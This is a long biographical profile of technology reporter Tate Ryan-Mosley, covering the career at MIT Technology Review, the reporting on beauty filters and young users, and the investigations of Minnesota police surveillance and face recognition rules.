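# Tate Ryan-Mosley: career and technology policy reporting at MIT Technology Review

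## Career from consulting to technology policy reporting

Tate Ryan-Mosley is a former reporter for MIT Technology Review, where they wrote about the social and political effects of technology from 2019 until January 2024. They came to journalism from consulting. At the magazine they worked first as a researcher, then as the data and audio reporter, and in their last years they covered technology policy. Much of their reporting dealt with beauty filters and the young people who use them, police surveillance (including an investigation in Minnesota), and the rules governments were drafting for AI and online platforms. They followed those rules in a newsletter called The Technocrat.

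The Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the magazine in 1899 and still owns it. The magazine now runs a website, podcasts, newsletters and live events alongside the print edition. Ryan-Mosley worked on several of these, which is part of why their job titles are hard to follow.

### Before the magazine

The main source for Ryan-Mosley's early career is a four-sentence, first-person biography that MIT Technology Review posted for an event in 2021. The earliest entry is a 2012 fellowship at the Kellogg Institute for International Studies, where Ryan-Mosley specialised in conflict and post-war development. The institute is part of the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, but the fellowship does not prove that Ryan-Mosley took a degree there. Ryan-Mosley mentions no degree in the biography, and where they studied is undocumented.

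After the fellowship, Ryan-Mosley advised big companies on strategy for emerging technology, mostly in the finance industry. They don't name the firm or the clients, or give dates. The work came "prior to journalism", so before the summer of 2019, when their first articles for the magazine appeared. It is unknown whether consulting filled all the years after the fellowship.

### Researcher, then reporter

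Ryan-Mosley first worked at MIT Technology Review as a researcher on special newsroom projects, according to the biography. An undated masthead lists them as editorial research manager. That title fits this stage of their career, but the masthead doesn't show when they took it up or how long they held it.

An old copy of Ryan-Mosley's contributor page at MIT Technology Review lists two articles from June 26, 2019, both about space. One, written with Erin Winick and Konstantin Kakaes, reported that the number of satellites in orbit could grow fivefold within a decade. The other was a guide to the Mars missions due to launch in 2020, which included American, Chinese and European vehicles. In an August 2019 article, Ryan-Mosley argued that older people were not to blame for rising American health-care costs, since the per-person allocation for those over 65 was shrinking.

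In October 2019 Ryan-Mosley wrote that researchers were finally getting better at predicting organised conflict. The magazine also applied one of the new forecasting techniques to violence in Ethiopia since the election of Abiy Ahmed, who had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. Of the articles from this period, this one best explains the "data" in their later title, because it uses numbers as a source, as other reporting uses interviews. The subject was also close to the one Ryan-Mosley had studied at the Kellogg Institute seven years before, though nothing shows that the fellowship led to the assignment.

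Ryan-Mosley's articles from early 2020 show little sign yet of a specialty in surveillance or regulation. One in February covered five broad trends that would shape the coming decades, and one in April covered why some covid-19 tests in the United States were taking more than a week. Ryan-Mosley attributed the delays to a messy network of laboratories whose problems were serious but fixable.

Ryan-Mosley turned to technology policy reporting in the summer of 2020. The change shows most clearly in the listings of MIT Technology Review Italia, the magazine's Italian edition, which translated many of their articles. On June 8 it ran their article on Hamid Khan, the founder of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against surveillance by the Los Angeles police. An article on the problems of face recognition followed in August. In September Ryan-Mosley wrote about Facebook's plan to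 stop accepting new political ads a few days before the US election, under an Italian headline saying, in effect, that the ban solved nothing. They kept returning to policing, face recognition and the conduct of online platforms for the rest of their time at the magazine.

Ryan-Mosley's job title also changed around this time. An undated, archived staff list from MIT Technology Review has Ryan-Mosley as "Reporter, data and audio". It also lists Eileen Guo as a senior reporter and Gideon Lichfield as editor in chief. *MIT Tech Review hires Guo as senior reporter* (Ahmed, 2020) announced Guo's arrival on October 16, 2020, and *MIT Tech Review hires Honan as editor in chief* (Roush, 2021) gave August 17, 2021 as the date Mat Honan was to start in that post. The list therefore dates from between those two days, and Ryan-Mosley had become a reporter by August 17, 2021.

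Guo formally covered technology policy at that point, and is listed as senior reporter for tech policy, ethics and social issues. Ryan-Mosley's title included two reporting methods, data and sound, but no subject. In the 2021 biography, Ryan-Mosley described their own subject as "the social and political impact of new technologies".

### The audio work

The audio half of the job involved In Machines We Trust, the magazine's podcast about AI in daily life. Jennifer Strong, the senior editor for podcasts and live journalism, hosted the show, which ran for three seasons from 2020 to 2023. Episodes covered topics from software that listens for signs of illness in the voice to the use of satellites in farming. Some were live recordings, including a conversation with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In an oral history strand, people described turning points in computing that they had witnessed.

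Ryan-Mosley had a supporting role on MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust*. In the farewell episode, the team credited Strong and Emma Cillekens with creating the series, and Cillekens and Anthony Green with producing it. The team named Lichfield, Honan and executive editor Michael Reilly as the editors, "with support from Karen Hao and Tate Ryan Mosley". Hao and Ryan-Mosley therefore helped with the editing, which includes shaping scripts and checking the reporting, but the credit does not specify which of these tasks Ryan-Mosley did.

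The credits of individual episodes suggest that this help had tapered off by the end. Ryan-Mosley is not credited on any of the five episodes released just before the farewell. Strong, Cillekens and sometimes Green produced those episodes, Honan edited them, and an outside journalist, Hilke Schellmann, reported the one on voice analysis. By then Ryan-Mosley was writing mostly about policy.

In their farewell, the podcast's team counted 19 award nominations for the show over its three seasons, without breaking them down by episode or person. There is no record of an award to Ryan-Mosley personally. When the show closed, its makers invited listeners to follow them to a new programme, SHIFT, while Ryan-Mosley stayed at the magazine.

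### The move to policy

Ryan-Mosley later became senior tech policy reporter, but the date of the change is uncertain. MIT Technology Review posted a biography for a 2023 event with the title "Reporter, Data & Audio", but its text matches the 2021 version word for word. It no longer described Ryan-Mosley's work, so it doesn't help date the change.

A later listing from MIT Technology Review Italia has twelve pieces by Ryan-Mosley, dated between July 2022 and January 2024. Eight are filed under "ethics and technology", but the section labels are loose, since in 2019 the Italian edition filed the satellite story under artificial intelligence. The three from 2022 cover cooperation between police and private companies, the "Instagram face" as a standard of beauty, and the spread of digital surveillance among the governments that met at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc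 that includes China and Russia.

Nearly all of the nine pieces from July 2023 onwards are about policy or institutions working out how to handle a new technology. One covered how technology companies had gained access to Americans' tax data. Others dealt with the fight over encrypted messaging, a technical standard for labelling AI-made images, and the White House's executive order on AI. Ryan-Mosley also wrote about Boston's city government, which employs its own product managers to run its technology, and Yale, which had never considered banning ChatGPT. The last piece of 2023, which the Italian edition published on December 1, covered lawmakers' response to a case in which high-school students had used AI to make fake pornographic images.

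Four of these nine appeared in October 2023. That pace suits a newsletter writer better than a reporter working on long data projects, so Ryan-Mosley had in practice changed jobs by the second half of 2023, whatever the event page said.

### Departure

On January 5, 2024, during their final weeks at the magazine, Ryan-Mosley published an outlook on AI policy around the world with two colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä and Zeyi Yang. Government Technology, a trade publication for public officials, ran a follow-up on the lessons of the previous year as *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI*, by way of the Tribune News Service. The business news site PYMNTS carried it on January 26 as *Four Lessons From 2023 That Tell Us Where AI Regulation is Going* (Ryan-Mosley, 2024).

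That date, the latest attached to their name, is for a repost. The Italian edition published their last known new article, about technology in the 2024 elections, on January 22, 2024. Its translations of earlier pieces came out one to twelve days after the English originals, so the English original of this one probably dates from mid-January.

Ryan-Mosley seems to have said goodbye to readers in the same article. According to an apparently machine-written summary on the aggregator site Best of AI, *Three technology trends shaping 2024's elections*, the article ended with a personal note announcing that they were leaving MIT Technology Review for opportunities outside journalism and encouraging readers to keep following the magazine's coverage. The summary could be wrong, but it fits the bylines, since no later article by Ryan-Mosley has come to light. No staff page or announcement from a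 later employer has come to light either, and what they did after January 2024 is unknown.

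## Reporting on beauty filters and young users

Ryan-Mosley reported on beauty filters from the spring of 2021 to the autumn of 2023. These filters alter a face in a photo or video, for example by smoothing the skin or reshaping the features. In five articles and a podcast episode, Ryan-Mosley argued that filters were pushing girls towards a single look, and that companies had released them to children with little research into the effects. Later research supports the first claim. Whether filters harm their users is still disputed, and by 2026 the dispute had reached the courts.

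### How a filter changes a face

Ryan-Mosley explained how beauty filters work in *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2021. The software finds a face in the camera image, then lays an invisible template of dozens of dots over it to form a mesh, and attaches graphics to the mesh. The same technique can change someone's eye colour or add devil horns to their head.

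Some beauty filters only touch up the image by blending skin tones or brightening the eyes. Others, called distortion effects, change the size and shape of features, giving the user bigger lips or a narrower jaw. These effects cause most of the controversy because they imitate cosmetic surgery.

### The podcast episode and the first story

Ryan-Mosley's earliest known work on the subject is "The AI of the beholder", an episode of the magazine's podcast, In Machines We Trust. It covered beauty filters and software that ranks people's looks. The guests were Lauren Rhue, a professor of information systems, and Shafee Hassan, the founder of Qoves Studio, who believes his software can show people which cosmetic changes would improve their lives. Ryan-Mosley usually had a supporting role on the podcast but was the only credited reporter on this episode.

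MIT Technology Review released the episode on March 15, 2023, two days after Ryan-Mosley's article on the Bold Glamour filter, and linked to that article in the notes. The episode was almost certainly a repeat, although the magazine didn't label it as an encore, as it did another repeat that month. Another podcast directory lists MIT Technology Review's *The AI of the beholder* (2021) with the same description and a date of March 31, 2021. The credits also suggest the earlier date, since they list Michael Reilly and Bobbie Johnson as editors, while Mat Honan edited most of the episodes around it in 2023.

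The April 2021 story came out shortly after the episode. Ryan-Mosley built it around two sisters, Veronica and Sophia. Veronica, then 19, had started using filters at 14 and remembered using them as a joke, until she found an old picture and realized she had been trying to look good. Sophia, who was in fifth grade when filters arrived, said she and her friends had wanted to look good from the start.

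Ryan-Mosley also interviewed Caroline Rocha, a makeup artist who turned to filters after a bereavement and a stroke. Filters gave her a way to experiment and a community of artists, and she began making her own filters. Later she met women who refused to be seen without a filter, and noticed that she wanted a thinner nose and bigger lips herself. She stopped using distortion effects unless they were clearly humorous or dramatic.

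The researchers in the story had less evidence than its headline suggests. None of the three had measured how a filter affects the person using it. Claire Pescott of the University of South Wales had run focus groups with preteens, in which boys liked filters for the funny ears and girls liked them for the flawless skin. Krista Crotty, who worked at an eating disorder centre in Minnesota, saw more anxiety in patients who looked different online than in person. Jeremy Bailenson, who runs a virtual reality laboratory at Stanford, had found that people with taller avatars behave more confidently. He expected filtered video to have a similar effect but said he hadn't tested it.

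The companies' numbers were also of limited help. Facebook counted more than 600 million people who had used at least one of its augmented-reality effects, but that total included effects such as puppy ears as well as beauty filters. It would say only that "Appearance" was among its ten most popular filter categories. Ryan-Mosley nonetheless wrote that beauty filters dwarfed the funny and artistic kind, and described girls as subjects in an experiment with little oversight, while acknowledging that there was very little hard research on the filters' impact.

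The reporting on company rules was firmer. In October 2019 Facebook banned distortion effects after an outcry over FixMe, a filter that drew a surgeon's markings on the user's face. It brought them back in August 2020 and banned only filters that explicitly promoted surgery. When Ryan-Mosley asked about the decision, a Facebook spokesperson pointed to the old press release. Ryan-Mosley also noted that users could avoid the labels on filtered photos by downloading the photos and reposting them.

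On July 15, 2021, mediastudies.press reprinted Ryan-Mosley's story as "Beauty Filters Are Changing the Way Young Girls See Themselves," a chapter in the academic reader *Social Media & the Self*.

### Colorism and the Niu experiment

In August 2021, Ryan-Mosley wrote about colorism, a prejudice against darker skin that also exists among people of the same race. Her MIT Technology Review article *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* opens with Lise, who moved from Haiti to Georgia as a child. Classmates, some of them Black, bullied her for her complexion, and she scrubbed her skin with her mother's bleach cream. On her phone, she saw lighter-skinned women getting the likes.

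Amira Adawe, who runs a Minnesota nonprofit that campaigns against skin lightening, told Ryan-Mosley that girls in her workshops didn't think of a lightening filter as skin lightening. She had emailed Snapchat to ask for a complete ban on such filters. Snap, its parent company, told the magazine that it prohibits discrimination and tests its filters on a wide range of skin tones. Ronald Hall, an expert on colorism at Michigan State University, feared that girls with very dark skin were the most likely to harm themselves.

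Ryan-Mosley concluded that filters and recommendation algorithms reinforce an old prejudice against darker skin. Part of the argument was conjecture. Halle, a biracial woman in her twenties, got more matches on dating apps than her darker-skinned friends, but none of the dating sites the magazine contacted would say whether they scored users' looks.

Amy Niu, then a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran the only experiment on filters described in the story. In 2019 she tested 325 college-aged women in China and the United States. By Ryan-Mosley's account, Niu photographed the women, applied a filter to some of the pictures without telling them, and then surveyed their emotions and self-esteem. Chinese women who saw edited pictures felt better about themselves, while American women, 87% of whom were white, felt the same whether or not their pictures were edited.

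Niu's dissertation, *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021), describes the Chinese part in detail. The procedure there was slightly different, as the 205 students looked at themselves live on an iPad and did not take pictures. The main comparison used the first 150, whom Niu randomly assigned to an ordinary camera or to the standard filter of B612, a selfie app. The filter lightens and smooths the skin, slims the face, enlarges the eyes and narrows the nose. Niu told the students they were reviewing a selfie app. Of those who had the filter, 93% said the camera was in beauty mode, though most did not guess the purpose of the study.

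The filter group rated their looks higher and reported better moods, but the effects were small. After Niu adjusted for how the women usually felt, the filter explained 2.7% of the variation in how they rated their looks and 4.3% of the variation in mood. She also used a word-sorting test to measure implicit self-esteem, meaning how readily people associate themselves with pleasant words. The filter did not improve scores on this test. One analysis showed a sharper fall in the filter group, but that group had started higher, so Niu thought the fall might be a statistical artefact.

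Because Niu assigned the women at random, the filter probably caused the lift in mood. That is evidence against the simplest harm argument, that seeing a filtered face immediately makes a woman feel worse. But the experiment cannot show what happens after the filter comes off, or after years of daily use. The Chinese students were also about 19 on average, well above the age of the girls Ryan-Mosley worried about. Niu did not compare women by skin tone in the Chinese experiment, so it provides little evidence about colorism.

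Niu expected problems later, when users went back to seeing their unfiltered faces. In a 2019 interview for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research looks at how Snapchat filters affect self-image*, she said early American results showed that seeing the enhanced image made women slightly more willing to have cosmetic surgery. Ryan-Mosley's story left this finding out. Niu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) still listed the paper with the full comparison of the two countries as in preparation a year after the story.

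### "Instagram face" and Bold Glamour

By then Ryan-Mosley was writing about the look that filters produce. The writer Jia Tolentino is widely credited with coining the term "Instagram face" in 2019 for a look she had noticed among white female influencers. In Connecticut Public's *In pursuit of 'Instagram face'* (2026), Tolentino described it as lifted cheeks, plumped lips, bigger eyes and a heart-shaped chin, much like the effect of the filters. Veronica had described nearly the same features to Ryan-Mosley in 2021. In the colorism story, Ryan-Mosley explained that the look spreads because photos with it attract more likes and comments, so recommendation algorithms show them to more people.

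Ryan-Mosley's story on the fight over "Instagram face" came out on August 19, 2022. They probably interviewed Florencia Solari, a professional filter creator, for it, since they later mentioned speaking to her at length for a story that summer.

Solari was also the main expert in the March 2023 article on Bold Glamour, a TikTok filter that sculpts the cheekbones and jaw and adds thick lashes. People had used it more than 16 million times in about a month. Most filters glitch when a hand passes in front of the face, but this one did not. Solari thought it probably used machine learning. TikTok wouldn't tell the magazine whether the filter used generative AI and sent a statement about self-expression instead.

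Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *Hyper-realistic beauty filters are here to stay*, took a side more openly than before, which the newsletter format allows. They wrote that filters, influencers and algorithms had together narrowed beauty standards in favour of whiteness and thinness, and warned that filtered faces would become harder to tell from real ones. The evidence had hardly changed in two years. Ryan-Mosley again cited Meta's figure of 600 million users, and added a survey by the beauty brand Dove in which 80% of girls had altered their appearance online by the age of 13. Neither figure measures harm, and Ryan-Mosley again wrote that research on the effects was minimal.

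### Self-expression or pressure

The companies describe filters as a form of play. Snapchat told Ryan-Mosley that its filters let people express themselves freely, and TikTok pointed out that it labels videos made with them. Some people independent of the companies agreed in part. Pescott thought filters could help children try out different identities, and Rocha's filters had helped her through the worst period of her life. Marghitu and O'Meara observe in *Seamful Sutures*, a scholarly article on face filters, that critics have emphasised harm to women over possible benefits. Ryan-Mosley's headlines fit that description, but her stories also covered the benefits.

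The critics see little value in being free to choose a filter if every filter produces the same face. Niu told Ryan-Mosley that filters erase differences between faces, especially in China. Solari, who found the technology exciting, asked whether girls should dream of becoming "the clone of a clone".

Research from 2025 supports critics who say beauty filters make people look alike. Swinburne's *New research finds Instagram promotes white appearances, cultural appropriation and plastic surgery* (2025) reports that Instagram filters share a "digital beauty template" that promotes white standards of beauty. Petrova (2025), in *Beauty ideals shift with socioeconomic status, new psychology study suggests*, describes a study of tens of thousands of edited selfies from Chinese social media. Large eyes and soft, youthful contours were common, and users in poorer areas made bigger changes.

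It is harder to tell whether filters make girls unhappy with their faces or whether girls who are already unhappy use filters most. Crotty's patients were already in treatment, so their experience can't settle the question, and surveys can't either. Two of the studies in Niu's review linked photo editing to body dissatisfaction, and a Chinese one linked it to greater well-being, but all three measured only correlations.

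*Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) takes its title from the finding of a newer study by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz. Niu had expected the opposite, reasoning that a better-looking version of oneself is encouraging because it seems within reach. Both results could still be right, since editing selfies is widely accepted in China and Niu warned that her results might not hold elsewhere.

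### The courts and the new rules

Ryan-Mosley returned to the subject in autumn 2023, when dozens of states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users. Their complaint mentioned visual tools "known to promote body dysmorphia", a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's looks. She interviewed the beauty journalist Jessica DeFino, who reposted part of the conversation in *The Legal Case Against Beauty Filters*. DeFino conceded that there was no robust data yet, and blamed this on a habit of dismissing girls' concerns as frivolous. She also doubted that labels would help, citing a British study in which disclaimers on retouched images often made people feel worse.

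A separate trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 revealed Meta's reasons for lifting its ban on distortion effects. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had joined Instagram at nine, said filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. Her lawyers noted that 18 experts convened by Meta had advised that filters could harm teenage girls. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had considered a complete ban "paternalistic". Meta let outside creators make the filters but chose not to make or recommend them itself.

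Zuckerberg testified that he wanted clear evidence of harm before restricting what people could express, and had not seen it. One of his executives had disagreed at the time about what to do without that evidence. In *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*, Feiner (2026) quoted an email in which the executive warned that hard data on causal harm was many years away. Ryan-Mosley's stories lean towards the executive's side. In March the jury held Meta and YouTube liable, as TheWrap reported in *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. But the case was about the apps as a whole, so the verdict doesn't show that filters caused the harm.

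In August 2026 Meta settled with states for up to $17.1 billion. Deese (2026) reported 29 states in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*. By October the number in NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026) was 47, plus Washington, DC and three territories. Meta agreed to block "cosmetic procedure filters", which imitate surgery or heavy makeup, for minors. It can still offer them puppy faces and subtle effects such as smoother skin. TikTok also restricts beauty filters for under-18s, but Snapchat does not.

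The states gave themselves two months to tell Meta which filters to block. Solari, whom NPR also interviewed, said they would first have to define beauty, and that fashion was already moving from Instagram face towards extreme thinness. Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old campaigner who had had an eating disorder, worried more about the subtle filters that remain, because she finds it easier to compare herself with a slightly edited face. The filter in Niu's experiment shows how hard it is to decide which filters to block. It narrows the nose and slims the face, as a surgeon might, but the students who helped Niu choose it liked that it didn't look fake.

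## Reporting on police surveillance and face recognition

Ryan-Mosley's largest investigation was "The secret police", a 2022 series on the surveillance of protesters in Minnesota. Ryan-Mosley and Sam Richards, an independent reporter, wrote it together, relying heavily on internal police records. Ryan-Mosley also followed the campaign to restrict police use of face recognition. In May 2021, Ryan-Mosley expected federal rules within days, but admitted the mistake two years later and argued for the kind of compromise that Massachusetts lawmakers are still trying to pass.

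### Operation Safety Net

Minnesota officials announced Operation Safety Net on February 17, 2021, shortly before the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who murdered George Floyd. A police station had burned down during the protests after the murder, and many people feared more violence around the trial. The plan put nine Minnesota agencies under one command. Officials promised to protect lawful protest and prevent rioting and looting. They said an intelligence team would share information about violent threats and out-of-state extremists, with federal help. They planned to save the full deployment for the closing arguments and the verdict.

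On April 11, a police officer in Brooklyn Center, a Minneapolis suburb, shot and killed Daunte Wright, a 20-year-old Black man, during a traffic stop. The operation deployed to the protests there the next morning, earlier than planned and a week before closing arguments. Brooklyn Center's council quickly banned tear gas, rubber bullets and the penning-in of crowds, but police kept using them. On at least two nights, officers briefly detained accredited journalists and took detailed photographs of them.

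Ryan-Mosley and Richards (2022), in *The secret police*, found that officers uploaded the photographs to Intrepid Response, an AT&T service that lets teams in the field share images, video and locations with a command centre. The State Patrol refused many of the magazine's requests for records of these detentions, but a photojournalist, J.D. Duggan, got his own file. Its three pages contained pictures of his face, body and press badge, with time stamps and maps of where officers had stopped him.

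The two reporters also obtained a watch list that the county sheriff's intelligence division had compiled, with photos and personal details of journalists and other people. A lawyer for arrested journalists wrote in court papers that the list included people who were only exercising their constitutional rights. The State Patrol and the Minneapolis police said they didn't know of the list, and the sheriff's office did not reply.

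Most of the other evidence came from thousands of documents obtained through public records requests and from more than two dozen interviews. Emails showed that the intelligence team had at least 12 members and shared information over a Department of Homeland Security network. Six FBI agents served on the operation's executive and intelligence teams. Officials had publicly mentioned federal help, but nobody had reported its extent. The operation cost tens of millions of dollars, including at least $25 million for the National Guard.

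The evidence on surveillance technology is weaker. Ryan-Mosley and Richards opened the article by describing expansive use of tools to search social media, track phones and collect images of faces, but for phone tracking and face recognition they mostly showed that the agencies had access to the tools. Police had obtained a warrant for Google location data, but it concerned the protests of May 2020, before the operation existed. Bruce Gordon, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Public Safety, said that the state's intelligence-sharing centre neither owned nor used face recognition. Free Speech Project's *Reports reveal Minneapolis police surveilled activists covertly and with racial bias* (2022), a summary from Georgetown University, nonetheless describes police using "widespread facial recognition" on protesters and journalists, although the first article documents no such searches.

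The operation's duration is also disputed. After the jury convicted Chauvin in April 2021, officials said they were winding it down. On October 25 a spokesperson told Richards by email that it was "not an ongoing operation". The reporters then obtained the agenda for an October 26 meeting of the "OSN 2.0 Executive Team". One item was the coming trial of Kim Potter, the officer who had shot Wright. Gordon replied that there had never been an "OSN 2.0", and that the name was an informal way of telling partners that planning would take place. He also denied that the original operation had amounted to large-scale surveillance.

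Gordon's explanation plausibly accounts for the agenda, since police had good reason to plan for another tense trial. But the emails show that officials kept using secured chat rooms and updating operational documents until at least October, six months after telling the public that the work was ending. Ryan-Mosley and Richards wrote that the operation still appeared to be running in February 2022, when Minneapolis police killed Amir Locke, but they cited no internal records that recent.

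They argued in the article that police surveillance had effectively ended Americans' ability to protest anonymously in public, but their new evidence came from a single state.

### What followed the series

The first article came out on March 3, 2022, as MPR News' *Sam Richards on how Minnesota's Operation Safety Net surveilled protestors and journalists* (2022) confirms. Privacy International's *Minnesota police continue surveilling journalists and civil rights activists* dates it to 2021, which is impossible because the article covers Locke's death. Ryan-Mosley discussed the series on a Slate podcast, *How Minnesota Spied On Protesters* (2022). Later in March, the journalism site Nieman Lab picked up another instalment, about the app that held the journalists' photographs, in *The secret police* (2022).

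There is no sign that the series led to a new law, a lawsuit or the discipline of an officer. The State Patrol did agree to pay $825,000 to journalists hurt at the protests, and a federal judge barred it from attacking or arresting reporters for six years. But that settlement came before the first article, which reported it. (The magazine had to correct the story, because it originally named the city of Minneapolis as the party that settled.)

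Two government investigations later supported parts of the series' account. In April 2022 the Minnesota Department of Human Rights reported that Minneapolis officers had used fake social media accounts to pose as Black activists, with no public safety purpose. One officer had used such an account to message a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and criticise it. In June 2023, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2023), the US Justice Department found that the city's police had violated the free-speech rights of people at protests, including journalists. The Justice Department had opened its investigation in April 2021, so the series can't have prompted it.

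Surveillance of activists in Minnesota became news again during the 2026 immigration crackdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026) reported that Homeland Security officials infiltrated group chats and obtained the financial records of left-leaning organisations that nobody had accused of a crime. The methods differed from those Ryan-Mosley and Richards had described, and this time the federal government was in charge. But the series' main complaint, that the authorities were watching people they didn't suspect of anything, applies here too.

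### The private guards

In July 2022 Ryan-Mosley and Richards (2022) turned to private security companies in *Private security groups regularly sent Minnesota police misinformation about protestors*. The article begins with the death of Winston Smith, a Black man whom US marshals shot in a Minneapolis parking garage in June 2021. Protests spread to shopping districts and parking lots, and the police couldn't keep up. Around 300 officers had quit in two years, and response times to emergency calls had risen by 36% in the first half of 2021.

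Property owners hired guards. New applications for security licences in the state rose from 14 in 2019 to 27 in 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *The secret police* (2022). The owners said they wanted to prevent damage, but the guards often ended up managing protests, which most were not trained to do.

The main finding was that one private security group regularly sent the police false information about protesters. Caroline Orr Bueno, who researches disinformation about the antifa movement, noted when the story came out that some of the material came from the far-right website AntifaWatch.

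Mother Jones (2025) later investigated the same company, Conflict Resolution Group, which had guarded the mall beside the garage. It credited MIT Technology Review with two details. The guards had played a protester's own song over loudspeakers at one demonstration after the protester posted it online, and a police lieutenant had written in an internal email that the guards' rifles, heavy vests and skull-patterned masks made them look like "heavily armed vigilantes". Through its own records request, Mother Jones obtained an "intelligence packet" that the company had sent to the police about a local activist. In another message, the company's founder told police he had helped identify members of an "ANTIFA cell".

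It is less clear what the police did with this material. A department spokesperson told Mother Jones that officers had assessed the reports on their content, like any other tip, and that the department had never had a contract with the company. The lieutenant's email suggests that at least some officers distrusted it. The guards could deter protest even if the police did not believe them. Rachel Lawrence, a protester, told Mother Jones that people stopped coming to demonstrations because they were afraid of the company.

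### Face recognition and the failed forecast

Face recognition software detects a face in an image, turns its features into a mathematical description and compares that with other faces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*. Police can use it to search a database, such as driver's licence photos, for faces similar to a still picture of an unknown suspect. With live video recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past. A bad match from either method can lead police to the wrong person. Live recognition would also let police follow people around a city, a danger that grows as the software gets more accurate.

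In May 2021 Ryan-Mosley published a story headlined "We could see federal regulation on face recognition as early as next week". The prediction had some basis, as around 18 cities had banned police use of the technology by the end of 2020 and members of Congress had proposed a pause on federal use. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's system had also wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. The headline gave no source for the prediction, but the trade publication Biometric Update, which covered the story at the time, attributed it to campaigners.

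No federal rules followed. Ryan-Mosley reported in July 2023 that five more local bans passed in 2021, then none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. The Center for Genetics and Society (2023) reposted the opening of that story. New Orleans overturned its ban in July 2022, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

Ryan-Mosley (2023) quoted the old headline in *How face recognition rules in the US got stuck in political gridlock* and told readers, "I was wrong." The piece ran in their newsletter, The Technocrat, the week the longer story came out. An editor had prompted that story by asking what had happened to the campaign for a ban, adding that he used face recognition on his iPhone all day.

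### A ban, no limits, or strict rules

Supporters of a full ban think police are likely to abuse face recognition if they have any access to it, and that Black and brown communities, which police already watch closely, will suffer most. They also worry that if they accept weaker limits, a ban will never pass. Better software wouldn't satisfy them. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts called the technology "dangerous when it works, and when it doesn't". Ryan-Mosley's Minnesota reporting is good evidence for their view, because officers photographed journalists during an operation that was supposed to protect protest. But it also shows that bans have limits, since police in Brooklyn Center ignored one.

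Police groups want no new limits. They argue that police are short of staff and that face recognition helps the remaining officers do more, which is a serious argument in a city like Minneapolis. Law enforcement officials in Vermont wanted their state's ban lifted because, they said, hundreds of children could be waiting for rescue. These are strong reasons to let police use the technology, but weaker reasons to let them use it without a warrant, especially if the law makes an exception for emergencies.

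Massachusetts had already tried something in between with a police reform law, which passed in December 2020 after the governor had first rejected it. The law required a judge's permission for a search, but it covered only image matching, not live tracking. It also set up a commission to recommend further rules. The members included a state police major, a police chief, a district attorney and representatives of the ACLU and the NAACP. The commission reported in March 2022, and in January 2023 lawmakers introduced a bill based on its recommendations. Ryan-Mosley thought this bill could set a new tone of compromise for the rest of the country.

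The best argument for strict rules is that they can prevent the worst uses now, while a ban may never come. Biometric Update reported that Crockford thought a ban was "politically impossible" in Massachusetts. Crockford told Carley of Commonwealth News Service that the bill was a win for both the police and the public, because police could still use the technology to solve very serious crimes.

Ryan-Mosley asked Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at American University who specialises in policing and technology, why so few places had passed such rules. Both parties support regulation in principle, but Ferguson said the fight between "abolition" and "don't regulate it at all" had left the country with no regulation. Police groups were happy without rules, and Republicans tended to side with them. Civil liberties groups would not settle for less than a ban. Nobody was left to negotiate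 the usual compromise in Congress, though Ferguson did not blame the abolitionists.

Ryan-Mosley called the gridlock "deeply unfortunate" and concluded that limits short of a ban "might be the most promising path forward". Some groups had found another way around it, including New York's S.T.O.P., which was campaigning against private uses of face recognition, such as at Madison Square Garden. Its director still expected calls for a police ban to return.

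Ferguson's account fits Congress better than it fits Massachusetts, where civil liberties activists helped to write the compromise. In an ACLU announcement, the director of the ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed a federal bill to halt government use of face recognition, even as her organisation campaigned for the state bill that would let police keep using it.

### What happened to the compromise

The state legislature's judiciary committee rewrote the bill in February 2024, a few weeks after Ryan-Mosley's last known article. The new text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2024), would have:

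- let only the state police run searches or ask the FBI to run them, including on behalf of other agencies;
- required a warrant based on probable cause that the person in the image had committed a felony, except in emergencies or to identify the dead;
- made police file a sworn statement with a court within 48 hours of getting the results of an emergency search;
- given defendants notice of the search and access to its records, including the other possible matches;
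- banned the analysis of moving video, live or recorded, while allowing searches on a still frame.

The bill combined a ban on live recognition with strict rules for matching images, two of the positions Ryan-Mosley had described. The committee approved it, but it never passed either chamber, and BillTrack50's *To implement the recommendations of the special commission on facial recognition technology* (2024) lists it as dead on December 31, 2024.

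Supporters tried again in the next session. The judiciary committee approved a Senate version in September 2025 and a nearly identical House version that October. According to the Massachusetts Legislature, the Senate version was still in the Senate Ways and Means committee on November 24, 2026. The House version was in the House Ways and Means committee in August. The session covers only 2025 and 2026, so little time is left. The reason for the delay is not public, but it can't be a refusal to compromise by the bill's civil liberties supporters.

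Ryan-Mosley's conclusion holds up better across the country. At the start of 2025, 15 states had some legislation on face recognition in policing, according to the Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013*. Some of those laws may be weak, but partial rules have spread further than statewide bans. Neither approach has succeeded in Congress. By October 2023, a bill for strong limits on police use was "almost certainly doomed", according to Biometric Update's *More statements, legislation but little progress on facial recognition rules*, and no federal law on the subject has come to light since.

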